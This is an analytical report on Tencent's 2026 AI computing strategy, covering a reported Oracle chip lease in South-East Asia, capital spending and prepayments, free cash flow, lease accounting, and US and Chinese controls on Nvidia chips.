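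Tencent long sold less of this computing power than it could have. In November 2025 Lau told analysts that a shortage of AI chips was holding back the cloud business, according to the Chinese business news service TMTPOST. Tencent had enough chips for its own use and, according to Morningstar, did not prioritize renting computing power to outsiders. Cloud revenue grew by between 10% and 20% throughout 2025.

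| Period | Growth in cloud revenue from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 10–20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 35% |

Tencent kept to this policy in August 2026. 卫夕指北 reports that management had no intention of reselling computing power, although Lau saw profit in it. By November, Tencent had changed the policy and given more chips to both businesses, and revenue from model-as-a-service had more than tripled in a quarter.

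Sources disagree on how fast Tencent's chip rental revenue grew. 卫夕指北 reports a rise of more than 30% from the previous quarter, while 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) gives the same figure as growth from a year earlier. The quarterly reading fits better with Tencent's statement that rental helped speed up cloud growth, because a business growing by just over 30% a year would have been growing no faster than the cloud business as a whole.

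The jump in growth supports Lau's earlier claim that chips were the limit, since sales rose when Tencent made more chips available. But WorkBuddy also contributes to cloud revenue, and its sales rose more than fivefold in the same quarter, which weakens this evidence. Tencent does not publish cloud revenue in yuan, so it is impossible to say how much of the growth came from WorkBuddy and how much from the additional chips.

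### Using chips or renting them out

When Tencent rents out a chip, it earns money immediately at a known price. Using the same chip for WorkBuddy may bring in less now but help win a customer who spends far more next year. Using it to train Hunyuan brings in nothing directly, but a better model could improve every product that uses it. These potential gains help explain why Tencent put its own needs first while chips were scarce.

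卫夕指北 suggests two reasons for the change in the third quarter: investors were worried about returns on AI spending, and more efficient inference had left Tencent with spare capacity. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, did describe a great improvement in how many tokens a fixed set of chips can produce. Both reasons are plausible, and the first would apply even if Tencent's researchers still wanted as many chips as they could get.

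Tencent was selling more computing power to outsiders while it reportedly had a contract for 100,000 chips from Oracle. That makes it less likely that its existing products were severely short of chips. Tencent may have lacked chips good enough for training, since those that serve cloud customers well are not always suitable for that. It may also have felt able to sell more because it expected the Oracle chips to arrive.

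Tencent again explained the third quarter's prepayments by citing both its own needs and those of cloud customers, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). The company did not say how it would divide the computing power between the two.

### Serving Chinese users from South-East Asia

Distance would not have prevented WorkBuddy from using the Oracle chips. The exact sites are unknown, but Singapore, for example, is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen. Light in a fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip, and a real connection might take 60. This delay occurs only once per request because the model can send back its tokens in a continuous stream. A task of 50 steps would therefore take three seconds longer, which a user waiting several minutes for a spreadsheet would hardly notice.

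The amount of data is manageable too. At four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens a day come to 400 terabytes, or an average of 37 gigabits a second. One modern undersea cable can carry hundreds of times as much. Storing the histories abroad would reduce the traffic, though images and large files would add to it.

Advertising is different because Tencent has to choose an advertisement in roughly a tenth of a second, before the page finishes loading. A 60-millisecond trip would use more than half of that time. The model also needs recent information about the user, which is stored in China, and each extra request for it would mean another trip.

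Chinese law is a greater obstacle for the other products. Under rules in force since March 2024, a company generally has to pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad the personal information of more than a million people in a year. For sensitive information, such as medical or financial records, the limit is 10,000 people. WorkBuddy has 10 million daily users and opens their files, so Tencent would soon pass both limits if it processed their tasks abroad. The rules exempt some transfers needed to provide a service, such as booking a foreign hotel, but Tencent would find it hard to use that exemption for work that its chips in China can do.

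Tencent could remove names before sending the text, but office documents often identify people in other ways. Some customers would object even if the law allowed the transfer. Guangdong province's government data agency, for example, is a WorkBuddy customer and would be unlikely to want its documents in an American company's data centre.

Chips in South-East Asia would most naturally serve users outside China. Guangzhou Daily, in the article that 东方财富网 carried, reported that a considerable part of usage already comes from abroad, but did not make clear whether this meant WorkBuddy or the Hunyuan models. Hunyuan certainly has foreign users, since Hy3 preview and later Hy4 flash topped the rankings on OpenRouter, which gives developers around the world access to many companies' models. Tencent also gave international expansion as one reason for its cloud growth.

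Even so, foreign demand was probably too small to use all the leased chips. If a fifth of WorkBuddy's tokens came from abroad, serving them would take about 8,000 H200s, based on the 40,000-chip estimate, or 16,000 at the busiest hour. Tencent could have rented the rest to foreign cloud customers if its contract with Oracle allowed that.

| Use | Could chips in South-East Asia do it directly? |
|---|---|
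| Training, experiments and synthetic data | Yes, with text that Tencent may send abroad |
| WorkBuddy and Hunyuan for users outside China | Yes |
| Cloud services for foreign customers | Yes, if the contract allowed resale |
| WorkBuddy, Yuanbao and Xiaowei for users in China | Fast enough, but difficult under Chinese data rules |
| Advertising and recommendations in China | No, because of both delay and data rules |

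The Oracle chips could have helped most Chinese users only indirectly, by letting Tencent move training abroad and free up chips in China for inference. According to 卫夕指北, the new US rule largely closed this route in November.

This division of work can free more than one chip in China for each chip abroad. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market under earlier export rules, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for generating tokens. If Tencent moved a training job from H20s to H200s, each H200 would do the arithmetic of nearly seven H20s, and each freed H20 could generate tokens almost as fast as an H200. The benefit depends on how much training Tencent was doing on such chips, which it has not published. By November, Chinese chips could also run the models in WorkBuddy and model-as-a-service,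 according to Mitchell.

Tencent had probably signed the lease by the end of June, when WorkBuddy was about three months old, so the product's size in November cannot explain the decision. If WorkBuddy was then processing a tenth of November's tokens, it would have needed about 4,000 H200s on average, on the same assumptions as the 40,000-chip estimate. If inference was a major reason for the deal, Tencent was ordering chips for users it did not yet have, which could have been a sensible bet over five years. Lau says that successful AI products often grow tenfold. Another tenfold rise from November's level would bring WorkBuddy's needs to 400,000 H200s unless its models became more efficient.

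## What Tencent spent in 2026 and what the lease would have cost

In the first nine months of 2026, Tencent recorded capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres) of 166.2 billion yuan, or about $25 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The Oracle lease would have cost about 47 billion yuan over five years, less than 60% of Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter. That is about $1.60 per chip per hour, far below the usual rental price but close to the cost of owning an H200.

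### Capital spending by quarter

The 2026 figures come from Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the second quarter and from its third-quarter results. The figure for the first quarter of 2025 is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 27.5 | 15% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 19.1 | 10% |
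| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.0 | 7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 17 or more (estimate) | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8 | 26% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 | 39% |

The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 relies on management's forecast that November that spending for the year would exceed the 2024 total of about 77 billion yuan. Tencent had spent 59.6 billion yuan by the end of September.

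Spending rose 176% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026 and 527% in the third. The second increase looks so large partly because spending was unusually low in the third quarter of 2025. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes the low spending that year to the availability of AI chips, not a change of strategy. Tencent was using Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips abroad at the time, while chip supply limited its growth in mainland China, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about four times the average for the first three quarters of 2025. The number of chips probably grew less, because equipment was expensive in 2026, according to Lau.

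Tencent gave investors little warning of the increase. It had set no multi-year target and had said only that its investment in AI products would double in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*. Analysts had expected second-quarter capital expenditure of roughly 32 billion yuan, about the same as in the first quarter, according to SentiSense's automated summary, *Tencent Posts Q2 Revenue Growth, But AI Spending Drives Earnings Miss* (2026). Management also signaled that AI spending would rise further in the second half of the year, according to the same summary.

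### Paying before the chips arrive

In 2025 Tencent usually paid for its servers after it received them. iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* describes typical payment terms of 60 days. Tencent paid out about 20 billion yuan in the third quarter but recorded only 13 billion of capital expenditure, because part of the cash was for equipment it had already recorded.

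In 2026 Tencent paid for much of its computing power in advance. A prepayment doesn't reduce profit right away, because the company exchanges cash for another asset, a claim on future equipment or services. The cost reduces profit later, as the company uses what it paid for.

Under the reported Oracle terms, Tencent's cost would have been $117 million a month if it had spread the upfront payment and the remaining rent evenly over the five years. Of that, $82 million would have been new cash and $35 million would have come from the upfront payment.

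The table shows how Tencent's free cash flow turned negative. The third-quarter figures come from Wei (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*.

| Billion yuan | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, after prepayments for computing | 52.7 | 2.6 |
| Payments for capital expenditure | −59.3 | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Payments on leases | −2.2 | −2.0 |
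| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without prepayments for computing | 37.6 | 16.9 |

The prepayments, which are the difference between the last two rows, were 51.4 billion yuan in the second quarter and 86 billion in the third, or about $20.5 billion in total. Tencent reports them separately from its payments for capital expenditure, so the headline capital expenditure figure leaves out a large part of the cash it spent on computing. In the third quarter, the two kinds of payment totaled 151 billion yuan, nearly three-quarters of revenue.

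Tencent includes these prepayments in its operating cash flow. Companies normally count payments for their own equipment as investment, so much of the money was probably for computing power that Tencent planned to rent. Some may have been for parts, as The Next Web mentions a reported $3 billion deal for memory chips with the Chinese manufacturer CXMT.

Sources disagree on when Tencent last had a quarter of negative free cash flow. Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) said the second quarter was the first since 2019, while the investor news feed Longport said the last one was in 2005. They may define free cash flow differently, since not every analyst subtracts lease payments and spending on media content.

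Prepayments explain most, but not all, of the fall in free cash flow. Tencent (2025) reported free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, it would have been 16.9 billion yuan without the prepayments.

Tencent's cash and deposits exceeded its debt by 146.9 billion yuan at the end of March 2026. By the end of September, its debt exceeded its cash and deposits by 13.7 billion yuan. Tencent paid 41.6 billion yuan in dividends in between, so AI spending was not the only cause. But the company was not short of money, as it still held about 511 billion yuan in cash, deposits and similar investments in June, and most of its long-term yuan bank loans charged interest of around 3% a year or less.

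Holloway (2026), in *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease*, found that the lease is consistent with Tencent's figures. Many other contracts would be too, because the upfront payment equals only a tenth of the two quarters' prepayments and its date is unknown.

Mitchell said in November that cash spending had peaked but might stay near that level through 2027 before falling. Yicai Global reported that prepayments should decline sooner because Tencent has now secured long-term contracts, and that their effect on cash flow may reverse in some quarters as Tencent uses computing power it has already paid for.

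### The fall in profit

Tencent's adjusted operating profit, which excludes items such as share-based pay, fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Adjusted profit for shareholders also fell 6%, after a year of steady growth, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Now Finance's *【騰訊AI燒錢】第3季資本開支飆逾5倍 自由現金流負691億人民幣* (2026) reported that analysts had expected the lower profit, but that revenue was below their forecasts.

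Tencent's new AI products account for the decline. Without them, adjusted operating profit would have risen 8%, to 83.3 billion yuan, so the products reduced it by 15.2 billion. The same calculation for a year earlier gives a reduction of between 4 and 5 billion. If Tencent measures its investment in AI products this way, that investment much more than doubled.

Most of the 15.2 billion yuan went to developing and promoting the products, since serving their users cost only about 2 billion more than the products earned. Research spending reached about 32 billion yuan in the quarter. According to Tencent's breakdown for the second quarter, research costs other than staff rose to 10.8 billion yuan from 5.1 billion a year earlier. Computing probably accounts for much of that increase.

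Tencent had not yet used most of the computing power it prepaid for, so much of the cost will reduce profit in later years. Depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment and buildings over the years they are used, is rising too. It was 12 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 7.3 billion a year earlier.

### The price per chip-hour

The lease price per chip-hour is the total price divided by the number of chips and the hours in five years:

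$7 billion ÷ (100,000 × 5 × 8,760) ≈ $1.60

This assumes that every chip is available from the first day. If Oracle had delivered the chips evenly over the first year and the contract had ended on the same date, the average chip would have been available for four and a half years, at $1.78 an hour. Tencent would also have paid for idle hours, so if it had used the chips half the time, each hour of use would have cost $3.20.

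Downing put the lease at 43% below the standard rate for an H100, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80. Rental prices were rising in 2026, which made a low fixed price more attractive. But the standard rate is a poor comparison for a contract this large, because multi-year commitments often get discounts of a third or more.

Tencent's earlier contracts through Datasection are a closer comparison. They were worth a little over $1.2 billion for at most about 15,000 B200s, or at least $80,000 per chip, compared with $70,000 in the Oracle lease, though Oracle may have been offering older chips. The Datasection price works out to at least $1.83 per chip per hour if the contracts ran for five years, or at least $3.04 if they ran for three.

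The cost of owning the chips is a better test of whether the price was unusually low. The table shows the estimated five-year cost of owning one chip. The estimates assume electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, data-centre space at $130 per kilowatt per month, and 5% interest on a debt that averages half the purchase price. An H200 draws about 1.3 kilowatts on average, including its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 draws about 1.9. The purchase and resale prices are rough assumptions too.

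| Cost over five years | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, with its share of server and network | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Data-centre space and cooling equipment | $10,100 | $14,800 |
| Electricity | $6,800 | $10,000 |
| Repairs and staff | $6,800 | $9,000 |
| Interest | $5,600 | $7,500 |
| Resale value at the end | −$5,000 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $69,300 | $91,300 |
| Cost per hour | $1.58 | $2.08 |

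If Tencent was getting H200s, it was paying almost exactly what an owner would pay, or slightly more with interest on the upfront payment included. At 5%, that interest adds about $260 million over five years and raises the price to $1.66 an hour. If Tencent was getting B200s, it was paying about a fifth less than an owner would, and Oracle would have lost money unless it had bought the chips very cheaply. So many of the chips were probably H200s or older.

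### How a lease and a purchase enter the accounts

When Tencent buys a server, it records the full price as capital expenditure, then deducts it from profit gradually as depreciation. At $45,000 each, 100,000 chips and their servers would add about 30 billion yuan to capital expenditure and 6 billion a year to depreciation for five years.

Under the international accounting standards that Tencent follows, a rental contract counts as a lease if the customer controls particular equipment for the rental period. If Oracle can move Tencent's work to other machines whenever it chooses, the contract may count as a cloud service instead, even if newspapers call it a lease.

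| | Purchase | Lease in the accounting sense | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at the start | The equipment | The right to use the equipment, and a debt for future rent | Any prepayment |
| Cost that reduces profit | Depreciation | Depreciation and interest | Rent, as Tencent uses the service |
| Counts as Tencent's capital expenditure | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Main effect on free cash flow | Large payment around the time of purchase | Payments over the term, plus any prepayment | Payments over the term, plus any prepayment |

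Comparing the lease with third-quarter capital expenditure therefore gives a sense of its size, but the $7 billion might never have appeared in that figure. Tencent would also have paid less upfront, 14 billion yuan compared with 30 billion to buy H200s, though the two options would have cost about the same over the full term.

Tencent's accounts show no sign of a new lease this large. Its rights to use leased property and equipment were worth 17.7 billion yuan at the end of June, barely more than in December. Depreciation on them was 1.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 1.6 billion in the second. A lease of 47 billion yuan would have added about 2.3 billion a quarter to that depreciation with all the chips running.

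The contract could still have existed. A lease enters the accounts only when the supplier makes the equipment available, and Oracle may have delivered few or no chips by the end of September. Or Tencent may have treated the contract as a cloud service and counted the rent in its running costs for technical infrastructure. Those costs doubled in a year, to 15.2 billion yuan in the second quarter, but they include other expenses, so the increase does not show how much computing Tencent rented.

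### Whether Tencent took the deal because it was cheap

Tencent may have sought the lease because the price was low, even if it had no special need for chips. At $2.80 an hour, the same chip-hours would cost $12.3 billion, so Tencent would apparently have saved $5.3 billion. It could also have hoped to rent the chips to others at a profit, if the contract allowed that.

Oracle had reason to offer a discount because it was building data centres faster than its business could pay for them. In its financial year to May 2025, its capital expenditure was $21.2 billion, slightly more than the $20.8 billion of cash from its operations. In December 2025 it raised its planned capital expenditure for the following financial year to about $50 billion. An upfront payment from Tencent would in effect have been a loan to Oracle.

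But the advance was worth much less to Oracle than the apparent discount. If Tencent's $2.1 billion covered part of the rent evenly over five years, Oracle would have had an average of $1.05 billion to use. Borrowing that amount at 8.65%, the highest rate in Oracle's recent funding round, would have cost about $450 million over the term, less than a tenth of the apparent $5.3 billion discount. The upfront payment would also have covered only about two weeks of Oracle's planned capital expenditure.

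The contract's length explains more of the discount. Lau expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028, and rental prices would probably follow. If the market rate stayed at $2.80 for the first two years of the lease and then fell 30% a year, it would average $1.98 over the five years. The discount would then be 19% instead of 43%, and a 19% discount is not surprising for an order of 100,000 chips.

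Tencent's forecast that prices would fall in 2028 also makes a bargain an unlikely motive. With that forecast, a company that mainly wanted cheap computing power would rent for a year or two and sign a longer contract later. Tencent was instead committing itself for five years while also buying expensive equipment and prepaying other suppliers, so it evidently wanted more computing power soon. The low price may still have influenced its choice of Oracle and the number of chips it ordered.

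### Management's case and investors' doubts

Tencent (2026) told shareholders in its 2025 results that its core businesses generated the cash to fund growing investment. Those businesses are still very profitable, but in the two quarters after March 2026 they did not generate enough cash to cover all of Tencent's spending.

Management defends the spending as an investment with limited downside. Mitchell told analysts in August that Tencent could earn a decent return immediately by renting out all its computing power, but preferred to build its own models for "superior economic returns over the longer term". Lau added that Tencent had "clear downside protection" because, in the worst case, it could rent out the infrastructure and recover its cost.

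The Oracle lease is one test of that claim. If market prices followed the same assumed path, Tencent could rent out a chip for $2.80 an hour in the first two years, $1.96 in the third, $1.37 in the fourth and $0.96 in the fifth. It would lose money in the last two years but recover the whole cost over the five years if customers paid for about 81% of the hours. How well Tencent's other computing power is protected depends on what the company paid for it, and it bought much of that equipment when prices were high.

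Lau expects the larger benefit to begin in 2028. By then Tencent will have finished most of the construction it committed to in 2026 and 2027, and can keep using the same infrastructure to train new models and generate tokens. But the efficiency gains he expects would also help competitors, and could lower the price Tencent can charge per token.

Tencent's shares fell more than 5% on the morning after its second-quarter results in August, Caixin reported. The Next Web put their fall since the start of the year at 26%, or roughly $170 billion of market value. It said investors worried both that Tencent was spending recklessly and that it was spending too little to catch up, since it had no model among the world's best.

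The second worry became harder to defend over the following months. Alibaba had pledged more than $50 billion for AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17 billion a year. Tencent recorded $25 billion of capital expenditure in nine months, on top of $20.5 billion of prepayments. Some of the $25 billion went to things other than AI, such as offices, but Tencent was clearly no longer spending less than Alibaba had promised. Investors still had little evidence on the first worry. In November, WorkBuddy's sales were running at about $500 million a year, roughly a third of the annual cost of the Oracle lease.

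## Why Tencent could not simply buy advanced chips for use in China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government licensed the sale of 150,000 advanced AI chips to Tencent in China, 50% more than in the Oracle lease. According to press reports, only about 10,000 of them reached Tencent there. The Chinese government also had to approve each purchase, and it approved few. The US still refused to allow exports of Nvidia's newer chips to China.

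### From the 2022 controls to the H20

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues US export controls, began requiring a licence to send China any chip that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. The limits were equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The rule stopped Nvidia from selling China the A100 and H100, its best AI chips at the time.

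Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that did AI calculations just as fast but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Good software could make up for much of the difference. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, one of the best open models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, BIS stopped considering link speed and applied the 4,800 limit to total processing performance (TPP) alone, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. The US government began requiring licences to export the H20 to China in April 2025, promised in July to grant them, and agreed in August to do so in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By then, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

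President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in August.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into the export rules on 15 January. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to send such chips to China with a presumption of denial, refusing them unless it saw a strong reason not to. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters still need a licence, which BIS can refuse.

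The table applies the two limits to the manufacturers' specifications. The TPP figures are calculations.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Review for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denial |
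| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denial |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 or more | 22,000 | Presumed denial |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The B200 and B300, which are Blackwell chips, and Rubin, the next generation, all exceed both limits by a wide margin. The figures for the B300 and Rubin are so high partly because TPP uses a chip's best result at any bit length, and these chips are especially fast with 4-bit numbers. Their lead over the H200 in 16-bit training is smaller. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) confirmed in July that the US still banned direct exports of Blackwell chips to China.

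To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must meet several conditions, beginning with supply. The chip must already have been on sale in the US when the rule appeared. Exports must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. The total sent to China and Macau must also stay within 50% of the amount of the same product that US customers have received since its launch. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip in this class only for China, as it did with the H800, because a chip with no US sales would have an export limit of zero.

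Other conditions concern the customer. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the security of the building that will house them, and list any remote users from China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The customer has to screen the people who will use the chips remotely.

Under the licence conditions, a buyer that rents out computing power, as Tencent Cloud does, must not share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Tencent publishes Hy4's parameters for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop Tencent from training its next open model on licensed H200s without the US government's permission. It is unclear whether BIS would enforce it this way, but the condition did not apply to chips that Tencent rented in South-East Asia.

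An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment on US soil before the chips can be exported to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to travel to the US first. They incur a 25% tariff when they arrive there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its share of the sales as an import tariff.

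The tariff would have made buying somewhat more expensive than leasing. If an H200 costs $27,000 before the tariff and the buyer pays the full tariff, it adds $6,750, or about 15 cents per hour over five years. That would raise the earlier estimate of the cost of owning an H200 from $1.58 an hour to $1.73, 8% more than the Oracle price. Tencent would probably not have gone abroad for such a small saving if it could have bought the chips for use in China.

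The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. An exporter could get a licence to send Tencent an H200 in Shenzhen, but would probably not get one to send the same chip to Tencent's own data centre in Malaysia. To use advanced chips in South-East Asia, Tencent generally had to rent them from a non-Chinese company.

### Licences and deliveries in 2026

By May, the US had licensed sales to about ten Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The approved quantities became public in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that the companies had asked for 3.4 million chips and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had approved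 about a quarter of them. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, twice Alibaba's 75,000. Baidu was approved for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

The 50% cap may be one reason BIS did not approve more. If all the approved chips had been H200s, US customers would have needed to receive at least 1.76 million H200s to keep the exports within the cap. For 3.4 million chips, that minimum would have been 6.8 million.

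The Financial Times gave a lower figure, reporting that the US had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Both figures could be right, because the committee's number for Tencent includes its subsidiaries and may include AMD chips.

A licence permits a shipment but does not guarantee one, and for months very few shipments took place. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial". In August the Financial Times reported that Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks.

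Deliveries did not grow much after that. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, AsiaOne reported. At $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips. Those sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter. In early November, Reuters still reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet let them in.

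Those 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, far more than Nvidia's sales to China in the quarter, so Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of them. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason, but Nvidia would have little cause to send more with so much unsold stock in Hong Kong.

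On the assumptions used earlier, ten thousand H200s could still complete a training run of Hy4's size in about five weeks if they were used for nothing else. But the main run for a model with five trillion parameters would take about a year and a half, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

### Chinese limits on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government took two public steps against Nvidia in 2025, neither of which made it illegal for Tencent to buy chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location, and the regulator said it was worried about tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September the market regulator announced a preliminary finding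 that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law after buying the network equipment company Mellanox.

The measures that did limit purchases are known mainly from press reports. According to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. In January 2026, in the week BIS issued its new rule, Reuters reported that the customs authorities had told agents that H200s were not permitted. The Chinese government published no general ban on the H200.

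China later allowed a small number of purchases. On 9 July The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, an American technology news site, that companies would have to state how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total for all companies might be below 200,000. If ten companies shared that total equally, each would get fewer than 20,000. Tom's Hardware reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, had to approve every purchase.

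The analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training capacity while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. The size of the deliveries fits that explanation, because ten thousand H200s help a company train a model, but it still needs Chinese chips for most of its other work.

Without a published quota, Tencent could not know how many chips the commission would approve the next year, which made it hard to plan what to build. Oracle, by contrast, was offering a fixed number of chips for five years.

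### Why the licensed chips ended up in Hong Kong

The Financial Times reported that the Chinese government wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would not lose customers. The US rule allowed case-by-case review only for chips going to China or Macau. Hong Kong met both requirements. US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020, but it has its own customs border, so chips can be kept there without entering the mainland.

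now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* reported that Hong Kong lacked the data centres to house the chips and that there were concerns about its power supply. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the 600,000 chips in storage would draw 780 megawatts, roughly 8% of the city's peak electricity demand. Tencent's own 150,000 would need 195 megawatts, about as much as a very large data centre uses.

The table shows how the two governments' limits applied to an H200 in each place. Only the US column comes from published rules.

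| Where the chip would be | US position | Chinese position, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Case by case | Approval for each purchase, in small batches |
| Hong Kong | Case by case | Allowed |
| Tencent's own data centre in South-East Asia | Presumed denial | No reported ban |
| An American company's data centre in South-East Asia, with Tencent renting | No general licence requirement for renting until November 2026 | No reported ban |

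When Tencent signed the Oracle lease, probably by the end of June, the US had already licensed it to buy H200s, but the Chinese government had let almost none into the country. If Oracle was offering H200s, then mainly Chinese policy kept Tencent from using the same chips at home. If Oracle was offering B200s, the US ban alone would have prevented Tencent from doing so. The Financial Times, in a report carried by Business Standard, blamed both governments but did not name the chip.

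### The visits from Guangdong officials

The same report said senior officials from Guangdong, the province where Tencent is headquartered, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. Reuters' summary of the report gives no dates or names.

At least one senior official visited Tencent in the weeks before the cancellation. ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026) describes an inspection on 8 October by Huang Kunming, Guangdong's Communist Party secretary and most powerful official. Huang met Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, and Yao Shunyu, who leads the Hunyuan team. The public theme was the use of AI in the province's factories. The inspection came a week after news of the lease broke, so it may have been one of the visits the Financial Times meant, but the public account doesn't connect it with Oracle or the choice of chips.

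If the reported visits also took place in October, they cannot explain why Tencent went abroad, because it had signed the contract months earlier. They could have made Tencent less willing to fight for the contract. Tencent could also have followed the request and kept the lease, by buying Chinese chips for its data centres at home and renting American ones elsewhere. It would take such a request seriously even if no law required it to comply, because it needs government approval for the games it publishes, among other things.

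### Tencent's stockpile

For several years, Tencent's executives told investors that the controls were manageable because the company had bought chips early. In November 2023, a month after the US stopped sales of the H800, Martin Lau said Tencent had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China and had been among the first to order H800s. He expected the stock to last for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan. In May 2025, after the US began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, he again said Tencent had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models.

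Lau explained this confidence in 2025 by saying that Tencent could train good models on smaller groups of chips than American companies were using, and could improve its software to reduce the number of chips needed for inference. By November, however, a chip shortage was holding back cloud sales.

Tencent has never said how many chips it had, but the research company Omdia estimated that it bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. If they were all H20s, they would match about 34,000 H200s in arithmetic speed but about 190,000 in memory bandwidth. They could serve a great many users, or train a model of Hy4's size in ten days, but training a five-trillion-parameter model would occupy all of them for more than five months.

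The executives' statements were therefore probably true when they made them. A stock of chips that seemed enough for several generations of models in 2025 could be too small in 2026, when Tencent planned a much larger model and WorkBuddy began to grow. The H800s were also about three years old by then.

### The Pentagon's list

The US Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. The list covers companies the department believes have links to China's armed forces or contribute to its defence industry, even if they do not make weapons. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake.

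The listing mainly restricts what the Defense Department can buy. Since 30 June 2026, the department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it also cannot buy their products through other suppliers. The listing does not by itself stop American companies from selling or renting chips to Tencent, or Americans from owning Tencent's shares.

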